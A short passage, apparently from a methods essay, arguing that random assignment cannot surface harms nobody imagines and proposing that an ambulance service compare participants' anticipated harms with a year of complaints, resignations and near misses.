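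Random assignment also can't reveal a harm that nobody in either group imagines. Rao and colleagues suggest that misuse and misinformation are hard for researchers and developers to anticipate because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Other participants may find that behaviour just as hard to predict. If the ambulance service later used the system, it could compare both groups' lists with a year of complaints, resignations and near misses to find harms that neither group had expected.
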